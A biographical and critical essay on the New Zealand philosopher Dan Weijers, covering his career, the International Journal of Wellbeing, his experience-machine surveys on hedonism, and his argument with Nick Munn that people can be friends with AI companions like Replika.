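# Dan Weijers: his career and his work on wellbeing, the experience machine and AI companions

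## Training, university posts and the International Journal of Wellbeing

Dan Weijers is a New Zealand philosopher who writes about wellbeing, pleasure and the ethics of new technology. He is a Senior Lecturer at the University of Waikato, in Hamilton, and a founding co-editor of the *International Journal of Wellbeing*, a free online journal that first appeared in 2011. He became known for his work on hedonism, including surveys about the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences they liked. Since 2021 he and his colleague Nick Munn have argued that people can be friends with AI systems.

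### Wellbeing, hedonism and experimental philosophy

Philosophers use "wellbeing", or "prudential value", to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it, as distinct from other ways a life can be good. Someone who dies to save strangers may live an admirable life and still be worse off for it. In his 2020 chapter *Teaching well-being or quality of life from a philosophical perspective*, Weijers gives the example of King Lear, whose life makes a fine story but is not one Weijers would hope for his own children.

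A theory of wellbeing is an attempt to identify whatever is good for people in itself, leaving out things like money that are good only for what they bring. Weijers introduces this idea to students by asking why they have come to class, then why that reason matters, and so on. Their answers go from passing the course to getting a degree, a job, money and a house, then to providing for a family, and finally to the good feeling that this brings. At that point people tend to run out of answers, but they remain sure that feeling good is worth having. Weijers takes this as a sign that feeling good is good in itself, though he grants that it is only a sign and that justifying the claim is the hardest part of building a theory.

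Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Hedonists value friendship and knowledge only for the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent. Other philosophers hold that what is good for people is getting what they want, perfecting their human capacities, or having several goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. In everyday speech, "hedonist" instead means someone who chases thrills and ignores the consequences. In *Don't worry, be happy* (2013), a notice about his graduation on the New Zealand news site Scoop, Weijers blamed the confusion between the two meanings on egoism. He said hedonism is a claim about what is good for people and does not settle whose good anyone should pursue.

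Philosophers usually test such theories on imaginary cases. One that Weijers teaches, adapted from the American philosopher Shelly Kagan, compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. One person has a loving partner and respectful colleagues, while the other's partner and colleagues are only pretending. If the second life is worse, then something besides experience affects wellbeing, which counts against hedonism. Weijers reports that most people judge it worse. Philosophers have traditionally made such claims about what most people think without collecting data. Experimental philosophers use surveys and experiments to study the judgements on which philosophical arguments rely. They might put the case to a few hundred strangers, then alter a detail and see whether the answers change.

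### From marketing to philosophy

Most of what is on record about Weijers's career comes from him. Weijers (2026) reports in *Curriculum Vitae* that he earned his first degree, a Bachelor of Commerce and Administration with Honours in Marketing, from Victoria University of Wellington in 2002. He returned to Victoria in 2005 for a graduate diploma in philosophy and stayed to earn first-class honours in 2006, a master's degree with distinction in 2008 and a PhD in 2012. His doctoral research on hedonism included experiments with students. His early lecturing at Victoria included several series on the morality of advertising, a subject related to his marketing degree.

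Weijers published his first work under the name Dan Turton. His *Publications* lists several items under that name from 2007 to 2010, including a 2007 review in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* of Fred Feldman's book on pleasure and a 2009 reply to an article on happiness economics. In 2010 he used both names.

He held a postdoctoral fellowship at Victoria from July 2012 to July 2014, then spent two academic years as an assistant professor at California State University, Sacramento. Waikato hired him as a lecturer in June 2016, and he has been a Senior Lecturer there since February 2019. His account of the doctorate and the fellowship matches a graduation notice that Scoop carried in May 2013, and Radio New Zealand introduces him by his Waikato post.

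Weijers has also published on subjects other than hedonism. He and the psychologist Mohsen Joshanloo have studied how cultures differ in their attitudes to happiness, including why some people are averse to it. He and Jennifer Richardson asked whether people's disgust at betting on terrorist attacks is misguided, given that such markets might help to predict attacks. In 2024 he, Nicholas Agar and Stuart Whatley published *How to Think about Progress*, a sceptical book about technological progress.

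### Teaching

Weijers taught a course called Happiness and Wellbeing at Victoria in late 2013 and has run one under the same name at Waikato since 2018. The Waikato course had 82 students in 2018, 101 in 2019, 77 in 2020 (when the pandemic moved it online), 85 in 2023, 153 in 2024 and 129 in 2025. He received the university's Teaching Excellence Award and his faculty's own award in both 2017 and 2018.

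Weijers describes his teaching method as covering less material and spending the time on practice. He stops several times in an hour's lecture so that small groups can invent objections to the theory he has just explained. The first essay is short and comes with a lot of instructions. It might ask whether the deceived life is a powerful objection to hedonism. Later essays are progressively longer and come with less guidance. In the last one, students often defend a theory of their own against the strongest criticisms they or Weijers can think of.

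In the sample marking scheme, three essays carry 60% of the marks, a journal 30% and quizzes 10%. Written work therefore carries 90% of the marks, which makes the course vulnerable to chatbots that write essays. Weijers and Stephanie Gibbons organised two small conferences at Waikato, in September 2024 and September 2025, on students' use of generative AI in assessment. He spoke at the first on learning outcomes and on cheating, and at the second on testing assessment questions.

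The same technology challenges his reason for teaching skills over content. He argued in the chapter that a course should train interpretation and argument because anyone can look up facts online. Weijers went further in the *New Zealand Herald*, where he called the skills that philosophy teaches "AI-proof", and he gave a school talk on that theme in July 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out. The label looks optimistic now that language models can interpret a text and argue a case. A better defence is probably that students need to judge arguments for themselves, whether a person or a machine produced them.

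Of Weijers's research students, Lorenzo Buscicchi worked on the subject closest to Weijers's own. Weijers was chief supervisor of Buscicchi's doctorate (2017–2021) on the nature, value and paradoxes of pleasure. In 2019 the two wrote for The Conversation about the paradox of happiness, the idea that pursuing happiness makes it harder to achieve. In 2021 they and Munn wrote seven short comic pieces on pleasure and self-interest for the website Daily Philosophy.

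### The International Journal of Wellbeing

The journal began over coffee in 2010, according to *The International Journal of Wellbeing* (Weijers and Jarden, 2017), the founders' book chapter about building it. Weijers was still a doctoral student, and Aaron Jarden, a psychologist, had a junior post at the Open Polytechnic of New Zealand. They thought too few journals published wellbeing research across disciplines, and that those few had more submissions than they could handle. Nattavudh Powdthavee, an economist then in Singapore, soon joined them as third co-editor. The first issue came out on 30 or 31 January 2011 (the founders have given both dates). Scoop's *Free online journal asks what makes us happy* (2011) announced an editorial team of more than 50 researchers, an interview with the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, and a contribution from Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology.

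The journal charges neither readers nor authors, which its editors call platinum open access. They contrast it with "gold" open access, where articles are free to read but the author or the author's university pays a publishing fee. That fee shuts out scholars without a rich employer, and Weijers and Jarden add that a government can end up paying for the same article four times, through the researcher's salary, a research grant, the publishing fee and the library's subscription.

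Their other argument is about cost. They put copyediting, layout and proofreading at about US$200 an article and overheads at about US$1,000 a year, and estimated that the journal could run on US$5,000 a year. In early 2016 the publisher Springer was charging authors US$3,000 to make a single article free to read. The US$200 leaves out the unpaid hours of editors and reviewers, but commercial journals also get most of that labour free, so the comparison with Springer still holds. An independent journal, however, has no paid staff to fall back on when the volunteers are busy.

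The Vic Davis Memorial Trust, which funds mental health work in New Zealand, paid for the journal's early production costs, and the Open Polytechnic hosted its website. Hamilton College in New York later took over the funding, and two Australian institutions have since contributed. Nearly all the well-known scholars the founders approached agreed to help, and the founders believe free access persuaded them. One of these scholars, the economist John Helliwell, told them it had persuaded him. The founders' explanation is plausible, but the experience of one journal isn't enough to test it.

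Writing in *The International Journal of Wellbeing* for its tenth anniversary, Weijers and Jarden (2021) counted 171 articles, a million full-text views and 7,740 Google Scholar citations, or about 45 citations per article. A few very popular papers probably pull that average up. The best known may be *The Challenge of Defining Wellbeing* (2012), whose lead author, Rachel Dodge, was a part-time doctoral student in Cardiff. By March 2016 it had 151 citations on Google Scholar and 28 on Web of Science, which counts a narrower set of journals.

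The anniversary editorial acknowledges several problems. Most of the articles came from psychology. Fewer than hoped came from philosophy or economics, and not many crossed disciplines. Reviewers had become hard to find, and the volunteers could not publish as fast as they had planned. Predatory journals, which charge authors and offer little in return, had made some researchers suspicious of all open-access publishing, and people kept writing to ask about the fee.

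Weijers said he was especially proud of turning down multinational publishers who wanted the journal. The editors estimated that staying independent had saved researchers and readers between US$651,000 and US$40 million. They got the lower figure by multiplying 217 published items by a US$3,000 fee. For the higher figure, they assumed that each of a million views would otherwise have been a US$40 purchase, which is hard to believe because many of those readers would have used a library or gone without. The actual saving must be near the bottom of the range, and perhaps below it.

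Weijers and Jarden still run the International Journal of Wellbeing. In mid-2026 its *Editorial Team* page listed thirteen editors, with those two at the top. Powdthavee stepped down as co-editor after two years and now sits on the advisory board. A charitable trust owns the journal, and its rules bar the trustees, Weijers and Jarden, from profiting.

In August 2026 the journal's editors had to defend in print their decision to publish a set of papers based on the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of more than 200,000 people in over twenty countries. In *A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study* (2026), the economist David Blanchflower objected that seven of the eight country papers simply reported averages, and that the same group of authors had already published the findings in 91 other papers, most of which they did not cite. The editors had invited his critique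 and published it alongside a reply from the study's team.

In *Editorial processes in the International Journal of Wellbeing*, Weijers and Jarden (2026) explained that the papers were invited and had not gone through the usual double-blind review, in which the journal rejects up to 98% of submissions in some years. Tim Lomas, who co-edits the journal and is on the study team, proposed the issue and managed the reviews, choosing outside reviewers partly on the authors' recommendations. Jarden was a co-author of the Hong Kong paper. The two founders made the final decision to publish and stand by it.

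The study team has a fair answer to the question of whether the papers had anything new in them. In *Exploring the Nuances of Well-Being*, VanderWeele points out that flourishing rises with education in most countries but falls with it in Australia and Hong Kong, and that married people report more of it in many places but less in India and Tanzania. An average across countries hides these differences. The review process is harder to defend, because a member of the team that wrote the papers also oversaw their review. External reviewers reduce that conflict of interest but don't remove it. To their credit, the editors disclosed all this and gave their critic 38 pages.

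### Policy advice

Weijers has advised officials for about as long as he has been an editor. In 2010 and 2011 he advised the New Zealand Treasury's wellbeing group on its Living Standards Framework, a scheme for judging policy by its effects on people's lives as well as on the economy. In April 2012 he attended a United Nations meeting on happiness and wellbeing that Bhutan had called, and joined its working group of experts. He says the invitation came from Bhutan's prime minister, but according to the 2013 graduation notice it came from the king. In his paper for the meeting, he argued that national accounts of wellbeing would make governments more accountable and so more efficient. The Treasury later paid him NZ$12,000 for a background paper, which he wrote with Udayan Mukherjee and presented to officials in October 2016. It is difficult to say how much his work influenced the Treasury,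 because the account of that influence is his own.

His interest in policy follows from his philosophy. He told Scoop in 2013 that if suffering is what matters, the harm climate change will do to the future poor far outweighs the small pleasures that already happy rich people get from unnecessary emissions. In *Wellbeing and Public Policy*, Weijers and Morrison (2018) identified three difficulties in turning that sort of reasoning into government practice, which were measurement (how to measure wellbeing), representation (whose wellbeing to count) and engagement (how to give all New Zealanders a part in settling both).

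By 2025, when Weijers published *Wellbeing and policy in New Zealand*, the Treasury's framework included an interactive dashboard of wellbeing data and a cost-benefit tool that covers many areas of life. Weijers, a former adviser who helped with the project, credits these tools with closer work between agencies and more open reporting on what policies achieve. He also has many complaints. He wants the government to take the environment more seriously, fill gaps in the data, report more often and train its policymakers better. He also proposes a citizens' assembly on wellbeing, which would partly address the worry about engagement.

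### Radio and public work

Weijers first worked in radio in 2009, when he co-hosted *The Meaning of Life*, a philosophy programme on Human FM. Since May 2024 he has had a monthly slot, *Philosophy Now*, on Radio New Zealand's evening programme *Nights*. RNZ advertises it as a look at life's big issues with the host Emile Donovan, from love and death to whether it is right to keep a pet goldfish. The episode of 8 May 2025 was about bucket lists and whether ticking things off gives a life meaning (RNZ, *Philosophy Now*, 2025). He asks his students similar questions in more technical terms. He also talks regularly in schools, and since October 2016 he has run a fortnightly amateur philosophy group in Hamilton.

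Weijers's largest recent job within the profession was organising the 2026 conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy (AAP). The association has met every year since 1923 and usually draws 200 to 300 philosophers. The AAP chose Waikato as host for 5 to 9 July 2026 and named Weijers lead organiser, on a committee that included Justine Kingsbury, Tracy Bowell and Stephanie Gibbons. The programme listed a keynote by Michael Lynch of the University of Connecticut on why democracy needs the truth about history.

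## Hedonism and the experience machine: arguments and surveys

Most of Weijers's work on hedonism concerns the experience machine, a thought experiment that the American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and retold in *The Examined Life* (1989). Users would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes on their heads. Nozick expected nearly everyone to refuse to plug in, and took this to mean that people care about more than how their lives feel.

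In Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine, users plug in for two years at a time, and in his 1989 version they plug in for life. In both, he tells readers not to stay out for other people's sake, since everyone else can plug in too.

### The argument against hedonism

The argument has five steps. The second and third come from slides by Weijers and Nicholls (2018), and the rest come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Experience Machine*.

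1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine is better for a person than an ordinary life, because it contains more pleasure.
2. Most reasonable people say they would rather live in reality, even when told to ignore their duties to others.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself, and not just for the pleasure it brings.
4. The best explanation of why reality matters in itself to so many people is that it really is good for people in itself.
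5. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people in itself, and hedonism is false.

Steps 3 and 4 are inferences to the best explanation, so a better explanation of the refusals would undo the argument. That most people value something doesn't prove it is valuable, so the argument isn't a strict proof, although some philosophers have treated it as one. Weijers listed 28 authors who believed the thought experiment refuted hedonism or, more broadly, any theory on which only mental states matter to wellbeing.

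H. E. Baber raises a more basic objection in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* (2008), arguing that the thought experiment assumes that getting what you want is what makes your life go well. Only someone who already believes this should treat people's choices about the machine as evidence about wellbeing. If Baber is right, no survey of those choices could support or undermine hedonism. Step 4 partly answers this objection because it treats the choices only as a clue to what is valuable.

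### Weijers's own position

In four of the eight chapters of his doctoral thesis, *Hedonism and Happiness in Theory and Practice* (2012), Weijers examines whether the experience machine gives good reason to reject hedonism, and concludes that it does not. He defends "internalist" hedonism, the view that a pleasure's value depends only on how it feels from the inside. Fred Feldman has suggested an alternative in which pleasure counts for more when it is pleasure in something true. That theory can rank the real life above the machine life, so the thought experiment threatens it less.

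Weijers's 2011 entry "Hedonism" in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys the theory's varieties, its history and the main objections to it, including the objection that some pleasures have no value.

Weijers came closer to declaring a view in a conference talk, *Are Philosophers Happy?* (2019), where he called himself "a sympathizer with hedonism". He had compared philosophers with other people in three datasets, one of which included 96 professional philosophers, and in all three the philosophers reported being less happy. This is awkward for a philosopher who thinks happiness is important and believes they choose well for themselves. Weijers offered one possible response, that satisfaction, truth and knowledge are what matter. A strict hedonist could not accept that, so "sympathizer" seems accurate.

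Weijers is blunter in popular writing. In *Simulating Pleasure* (Daily Philosophy, 2021), Weijers, Munn and Buscicchi ask whether Nozick is "dead wrong" and compare Nozick's argument to a great-grandparent's grumbling about children who play Fortnite.

### Status quo bias and the reversed machine

People might refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They might worry that it will break down, although Nozick stipulates that it works. They might feel unable to leave their children, or find the tank creepy. They might also have a status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the current state of affairs just because it is current. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Weijers warned that such biases can skew people's judgements without their knowing it. Altering the scenario can therefore expose a bias that people may not report when asked for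 their reasons.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, turned the experience machine scenario around, an idea that Adam Kolber had proposed in 1994. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education described, a man in a black jacket comes to your door on a Saturday morning. He apologises, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program because someone plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake, and asks whether you would like to unplug.

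De Brigard gave different groups of 24 students different accounts of the life waiting outside. When it was life in a maximum security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed. When students were told only that it was nothing like the life they had experienced so far, 59% stayed. Leaving for Monaco would have brought students both reality and, presumably, more pleasure, so a preference for either doesn't explain why half of them stayed. De Brigard's explanation was that they did not want to give up the life they knew.

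These groups were very small, and De Brigard did not test Nozick's original scenario on the same kind of students, so the size of the bias is hard to estimate. Some accounts, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, give the most weight to the 13% who chose reality over the machine. That figure comes from the prison version, where almost anyone might prefer the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard again argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence people's refusals to enter the machine.

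If people prefer to keep whatever life they have, Nozick's scenario biased his readers against entering the machine, and De Brigard's reversed scenario biased his students towards staying in it. Weijers wanted a scenario that favoured neither side.

### Weijers's survey

On 15 August 2012, Weijers handed out survey sheets in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013; print version dated 2014) reports the results. Each student answered one of seven scenarios by ticking a choice and then briefly explaining it. Philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly.

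Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality and 16% preferred the machine. Weijers then sorted the explanations of those who preferred reality. About 34% showed what he calls imaginative resistance, rejecting part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Another 10% showed overactive imagination, adding something that isn't in the scenario. A further 9% said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing".

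The second category is doubtful because Weijers put people in it for calling the machine unnatural, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. These mistakes also can't explain most of the refusals. Without the 44% in the first two categories, about 37 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, still nearly three to one. Weijers's case therefore depends on biases that people don't report.

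In his other scenarios, he tried to remove such biases one at a time. In "Self", you still judge what you should do, but the wording is meant to reduce distractions such as fear of malfunction. In "Stranger", a man called Boris gets the offer and you judge what is best for him, on the assumption that people are more level-headed about a life that isn't their own. Two variants replace the stranger with a cousin or a friend. In the last version, "Stranger NSQ" (for "no status quo"), Boris has no single familiar life to protect.

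Rowland (2017) reprints the full text of Stranger NSQ in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. In outline, Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, switching regularly without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones happened in reality. He must now choose either reality or the machine for the rest of his life.

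In this thought experiment, Boris is choosing between reality and life in an experience machine. You have tried a machine yourself. It was vastly more enjoyable and varied than reality, and you had no idea you were in a machine. You felt as though you were making your own decisions and striving for goals, but you weren't really. Whichever he chooses, Boris will live equally long, forget having chosen, and believe he is in reality. Ignoring the effects on his family and on society, and assuming that the machines always work perfectly, what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself?

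Most of these details keep a particular bad reason from influencing the answer. The even split means that neither option is the status quo, and the guarantee that the machines work addresses the fear of a breakdown. The instruction to ignore the family separates what is good for Boris from what he owes other people. Your own trial of the machine is meant to make it seem less strange.

With all this in place, 42 of 77 students (54.5%) said that Boris should choose the machine. Rowland gives the sample as 82, but no whole number of students out of 82 comes to 54.5%. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the result is best read as an even split. The change from 16% is much too large to be due to chance.

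It is less clear that status quo bias caused the change. The moves from Nozick's text to Self (p = 0.008) and from Self to Stranger (p = 0.015) each made a statistically significant difference. The final move, which gave Boris his divided past, made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.457).

An earlier round in 2011, with philosophy and business students at Victoria, had given Weijers stronger support. 60% (75 of 124) chose the machine for a Boris with no status quo and 48% (45 of 93) for an ordinary Boris, a borderline result (p = 0.051). The wording was slightly different, since the 2011 students read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions. In later talks, such as *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers put the three steps at 16, 12 and 12 points. The last figure matches the 2011 round, not the published 2012 result.

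A defender of Weijers could reply that asking about a stranger already removes much of the status quo bias, because readers aren't giving up anything of their own. That is plausible, but people might also care less about whether a stranger's life is real, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Can a survey test the machine?

Basil Smith, a philosopher who ran experiments of his own, criticized this line of research in 2011. He objected that De Brigard's samples were small and consisted only of students. He also argued that no survey could work, because respondents cannot put themselves in the position of someone who really faces the choice.

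Weijers answered the second point in a 2012 article, "We Can Test the Experience Machine". He argued that the objection also applies to Nozick's thought experiment, because Nozick's readers were not facing a real machine either. If imagined choices are worthless as evidence, step 2 of the argument against hedonism has no support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people may judge better without the stress of a real decision.

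Weijers noted that Smith's survey, which covered two countries and a wider mix of people, got results fairly close to De Brigard's. On similar scenarios, Smith found 71% and De Brigard found 59%. Weijers thought Smith's extra emphasis on having to start life over might explain most of the gap.

Other critics say that philosophers' judgements should count for more than students'. Guido Löhr tested this in 2018 by giving philosophers several versions of the scenario. Their answers were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment or added to them. For example, one philosopher wrote about being unable to ignore "my husband and son".

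Smith's best objection was that a person who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone they know. What looks like a bias towards staying might therefore be a sensible attachment to particular people.

Weijers ran new online surveys of American adults. He asked the first group what would be best for them if a machine offered vastly more enjoyable experiences, including time with improved versions of their favourite people. Of the 140 respondents, 42% said they should accept. He gave a second group of 101 a version in which their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of contact either way. In that group, 68% said they should accept.

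Weijers concluded that people matter more to us than reality does. But the results fit a hedonist reading and a non-hedonist one equally well. Respondents in the first survey may have refused to plug in because they wanted to be with their actual friends rather than copies. On that view, real friendship is good in itself, which hedonists deny. In the second survey, that friendship was no longer available outside the machine, so it makes sense that more respondents chose to plug in.

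In the first survey, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, also found that people who were interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed more of the time in the past week, were more likely to say they should plug in. He tested a long list of traits without correcting for how many he tested, which he calls "fishing" in his slides, so these results are only hints until they are checked in a fresh sample.

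Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less invasive offers, including an "experience pill". Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. This suggests that the tank and electrodes put people off, but someone who takes the pill also gives up much less, since they still see the real world and live among real people while feeling wonderful.

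### Equal pleasure

Rowland identified a weakness in Weijers's scenario. Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one, so you could believe that reality is good for people in itself and still tell him to plug in, because so much extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. Rowland finds signs of this view in De Brigard's results too, since far more people chose the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

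The direct test of hedonism is to make the two lives equally pleasant, because hedonists then have to say that neither is better. Rowland rewrote the Boris story this way and gave it to 81 people online. Of these, 73 (90%) said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which is the hedonist's answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this mistake as serious enough to undermine the study, which seems too harsh. Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, while most wrote that reality matters in itself. A third box would have been better, but probably few people would have ticked it.

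Eden Lin had proposed a similar comparison in 2016, without a survey. He asks which of two lives is better when they feel exactly the same but only one is real. Nobody has to move from one life to the other, so the comparison avoids status quo bias.

In *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) reply that Lin has replaced the old difficulties with a "freebie problem". Because choosing reality requires giving up nothing in his comparison, even people who are almost sure that reality is worthless in itself might as well choose it, in case they are wrong. Their choice would then show caution rather than a belief that reality is valuable.

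This works well against Rowland's question, which was about what Boris should choose, but less well against Lin's. A free extra is a reason to pick one life over another, but not much of a reason to judge that life better. Weijers and Nicholls would have to show that people confuse the two, which is possible and could be tested with a survey. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer hedonists another reply, that people prefer the real life because it does some good in the world. That would make it morally better without making it better for the person who lives it.

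Weijers's surveys have considerably weakened Nozick's original argument. A change of wording raised support for the machine from 16% to about half, so refusals should not be taken as a simple measure of what people value. This does not show that hedonism is true, and Weijers does not claim that it does. He concluded in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism. The equal-pleasure cases are now the bigger problem for hedonists, and the freebie reply does not yet fully answer them.

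### Happiness across cultures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English-speaking countries, but Weijers's work with Mohsen Joshanloo covers many more. In a 2014 review in the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, they examined where and why people are averse to happiness. Whether this aversion conflicts with hedonism depends on the reason for it. People who avoid happiness because they expect misfortune to follow are still trying to avoid suffering, an aim a hedonist can share. But those who think happiness makes people shallow or selfish may be rejecting hedonism itself, or only making a moral point.

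Joshanloo and Weijers have also published several studies of wellbeing across countries. In a 2016 study of 121 nations, they reported that religiosity reduces the harm injustice does to people's subjective wellbeing, meaning how well they themselves say their lives are going. A 2021 paper with Michael Bond reported a similar pattern for perceived injustice and life satisfaction, which makes the pattern more credible but doesn't show that religion is the cause. More religious countries also tend to differ from less religious ones in income, family life and government, and any of these might soften the effect of injustice. People in religious societies may also be less willing to tell a pollster that they are unhappy.

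## The argument that people can be friends with AI

Weijers worked on the ethics of technology well before he turned to AI, in his papers on betting markets on terrorist attacks. Weijers and Richardson (2014) argued in *A Moral Analysis of Effective Prediction Markets on Terrorism* that if such markets worked, a government's duty to protect its citizens would outweigh the minor harm the betting might do. Weijers later took the same approach to friendship with AI, asking whether people who find it distasteful have a good reason to object.

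His colleague Nick Munn came to the subject through online games, arguing in 2012 that players can become friends inside a game's virtual world because they do things together there, as friends do offline. The two began writing about friendship together in 2021, when lockdowns had made the value of online friendship a practical question. In *Good friendships improve our lives. But can virtual friendships be good?*, Munn and Weijers argued that friends need not meet in person, since pen pals can be good friends, or be completely honest with each other. Whether a lie is compatible with friendship depends on what the liar intends. A friend who lies to protect your surprise party does you no wrong, but a house-sitter who lies about the wild party planned for your living room is probably not a friend.

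That paper was about friendships between humans. Later in 2021 they turned to Replika, a chatbot app that Luka sells as a companion. They had been reading posts in Replika Friends, a Facebook group with 34,000 members, many of whom called their Replika their best friend. Munn and Weijers (2021) suggested in *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends* that many people would treat these friendships as counterexamples to any theory that rules out friendship with AI. This is weak evidence on its own, because people can be wrong about who their friends are, so Weijers and Munn also needed an account of friendship that counted these relationships as friendships.

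### Does a friend need feelings?

Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, set out the argument they oppose as follows.

1. Friendship requires appropriate feelings, such as love for a friend or joy at a friend's success.
2. AI cannot have those feelings.
3. So AI cannot be a friend.

They call the first claim the appropriate sentimentality criterion and find it in most philosophical writing about friendship. Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson, for example, hold that friends must admire each other and that AI can only mimic admiration, so a person can have at most an "as-if friendship" with an AI.

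The second claim has a weak form, about the AI that exists now, and a strong form, about any possible AI. The philosopher Alexis Elder accepts only the weak form. She thinks existing robots are too simple to be friends, but that an android like Data from *Star Trek* could be a friend.

John Danaher, who also defends robot friendship, rejects the strong form. He points to *Star Wars* droids such as R2-D2, which seem to have the feelings that friends have. Weijers and Munn find it plausible that AI will one day have such feelings, but they expect many people to keep doubting it. They therefore deny that friendship requires these feelings. If they are right, both forms of the argument fail whether or not machines can feel.

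Danaher's second argument is that we can judge even human friends only by how they behave, so it would be arbitrary to ask more of a robot. In *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, an essay that won a prize at Oxford, Prvulovich (2025) replies that we can also draw on knowledge beyond the behaviour we see. A theatre audience doesn't believe an actor's grief is real, however good the performance, because it knows he is acting. Prvulovich thinks our knowledge of how chatbots work similarly gives us reason to doubt their affection.

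Weijers and Munn make their own case with examples. In one, Shelly and Sam wish their friend Charlie equally well, but Shelly is very emotional and Sam is not. When someone close to Charlie dies, Shelly is too distraught to help, but Sam turns up and does. Stronger feelings therefore don't always make a better friend. Weijers and Munn conclude that we value a friend's feelings mainly as a sign of caring intentions and behaviour.

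Sam still has some feelings, so the argument also needs cases of people who have none. People with depersonalisation disorder feel detached from reality and often cannot feel love. One person who had recovered recalled, "You know you love your family, but you know it academically". The appropriate sentimentality criterion implies that someone in this state cannot be a friend, a conclusion Weijers and Munn think we should reject. A defender of the criterion could reply that friendship requires only the capacity for such feelings, and that an illness may suspend this capacity without destroying it.

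The last example, an alien called Spot, avoids that reply. Spot has beliefs and desires but has never had the feelings that go with friendship. You and Spot have helped and made sacrifices for each other, and you ask Spot to stand beside you at an important ceremony. Your human friend Hamish objects that Spot lacks the feelings of a real friend. Hamish has those feelings, but he has often let you down when Spot did not. Weijers and Munn would keep Spot at the ceremony and give up the criterion that a friend must have those feelings.

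The example works well against the claim that a friend must feel love. But most readers will probably imagine Spot as a conscious being to whom your life matters. It is much less clear that something without experiences could be a friend, and many people think chatbots have no experiences.

### The inclusive account of friendship

Weijers and Munn call their alternative an inclusive account. It has two conditions, which are each necessary and jointly sufficient for friendship:

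- **Mutual positive intentions.** Each party wants good things for the other and believes that bringing them about is worthwhile.
- **A preponderance of rewarding interactions.** For each party, the rewarding interactions clearly outweigh the neutral and negative ones.

A friendship is stronger when the parties have better intentions and have had more rewarding interactions. The rewards can be fun, practical advantage or moral improvement, which correspond to Aristotle's three kinds of friendship. Many philosophers count only his highest kind, between virtuous people who improve each other, as real friendship. In *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers (2023) object that hardly anyone would then have a friend, and that two children who just enjoy playing together are friends.

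They understand both intention and reward by function, that is, by what a state does rather than what it is made of or how it feels. An AI has a positive intention toward you if your good is one of the goals that direct its behaviour. An interaction rewards the AI if the feedback shapes its later behaviour, much as pleasure shapes a person's.

A con artist who spends months in pleasant conversation with a victim he plans to rob isn't her friend, even if he feels sorry for her, because he cares more about her money than her welfare. Two colleagues who wish all of humanity well can fail the other condition. If they chat about science fiction after meetings, find the conversations dull and decide not to see each other outside work, they remain acquaintances.

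A person might talk to the same Replika nearly every day for years. Users report checking how their Replika is feeling and enjoying helping it discover things, so they seem to wish it well. They can stop whenever they like, which suggests they find the conversations rewarding, although people also keep up habits they would rather break. Weijers and Munn hold that Replika's makers programmed it to benefit its users, and that users' ratings of its messages work as rewards for the chatbot. They conclude that many people are probably already friends with a chatbot.

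The argument is less convincing about the chatbot than about the person. A film recommendation service also aims to please its subscribers and adjusts to their ratings, and nobody would say that it wishes them well. Weijers and Munn could answer that an AI companion responds to far more of a person's life, but that is a difference of degree, and they haven't said how much responsiveness turns a goal into an intention.

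### What Replika users report

The 2023 paper cites two studies to show that these friendships feel real to the people in them. For *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (2020), Ta, Griffith and colleagues downloaded 4,434 reviews of Replika from the Google Play store and kept the 1,854 that mentioned some kind of social support. Of those, 77% mentioned companionship and 45% emotional support. The reviews that mentioned companionship made up just under a third of all those downloaded.

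In spring 2019, Ta and colleagues also put open-ended questions to 66 users they found through sites such as Facebook and Reddit. Forty-three described companionship, and 23 said Replika had made no difference to them or that they weren't sure.

The other study, by Pentina, Hancock and Xie (2023), included a survey of 131 members of a Replika group on Reddit. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most human-like, they rated Replika 4.22 on average. But people can see something as human-like without being its friend, and some less involved users in the study said Replika was not a friend because it wasn't human.

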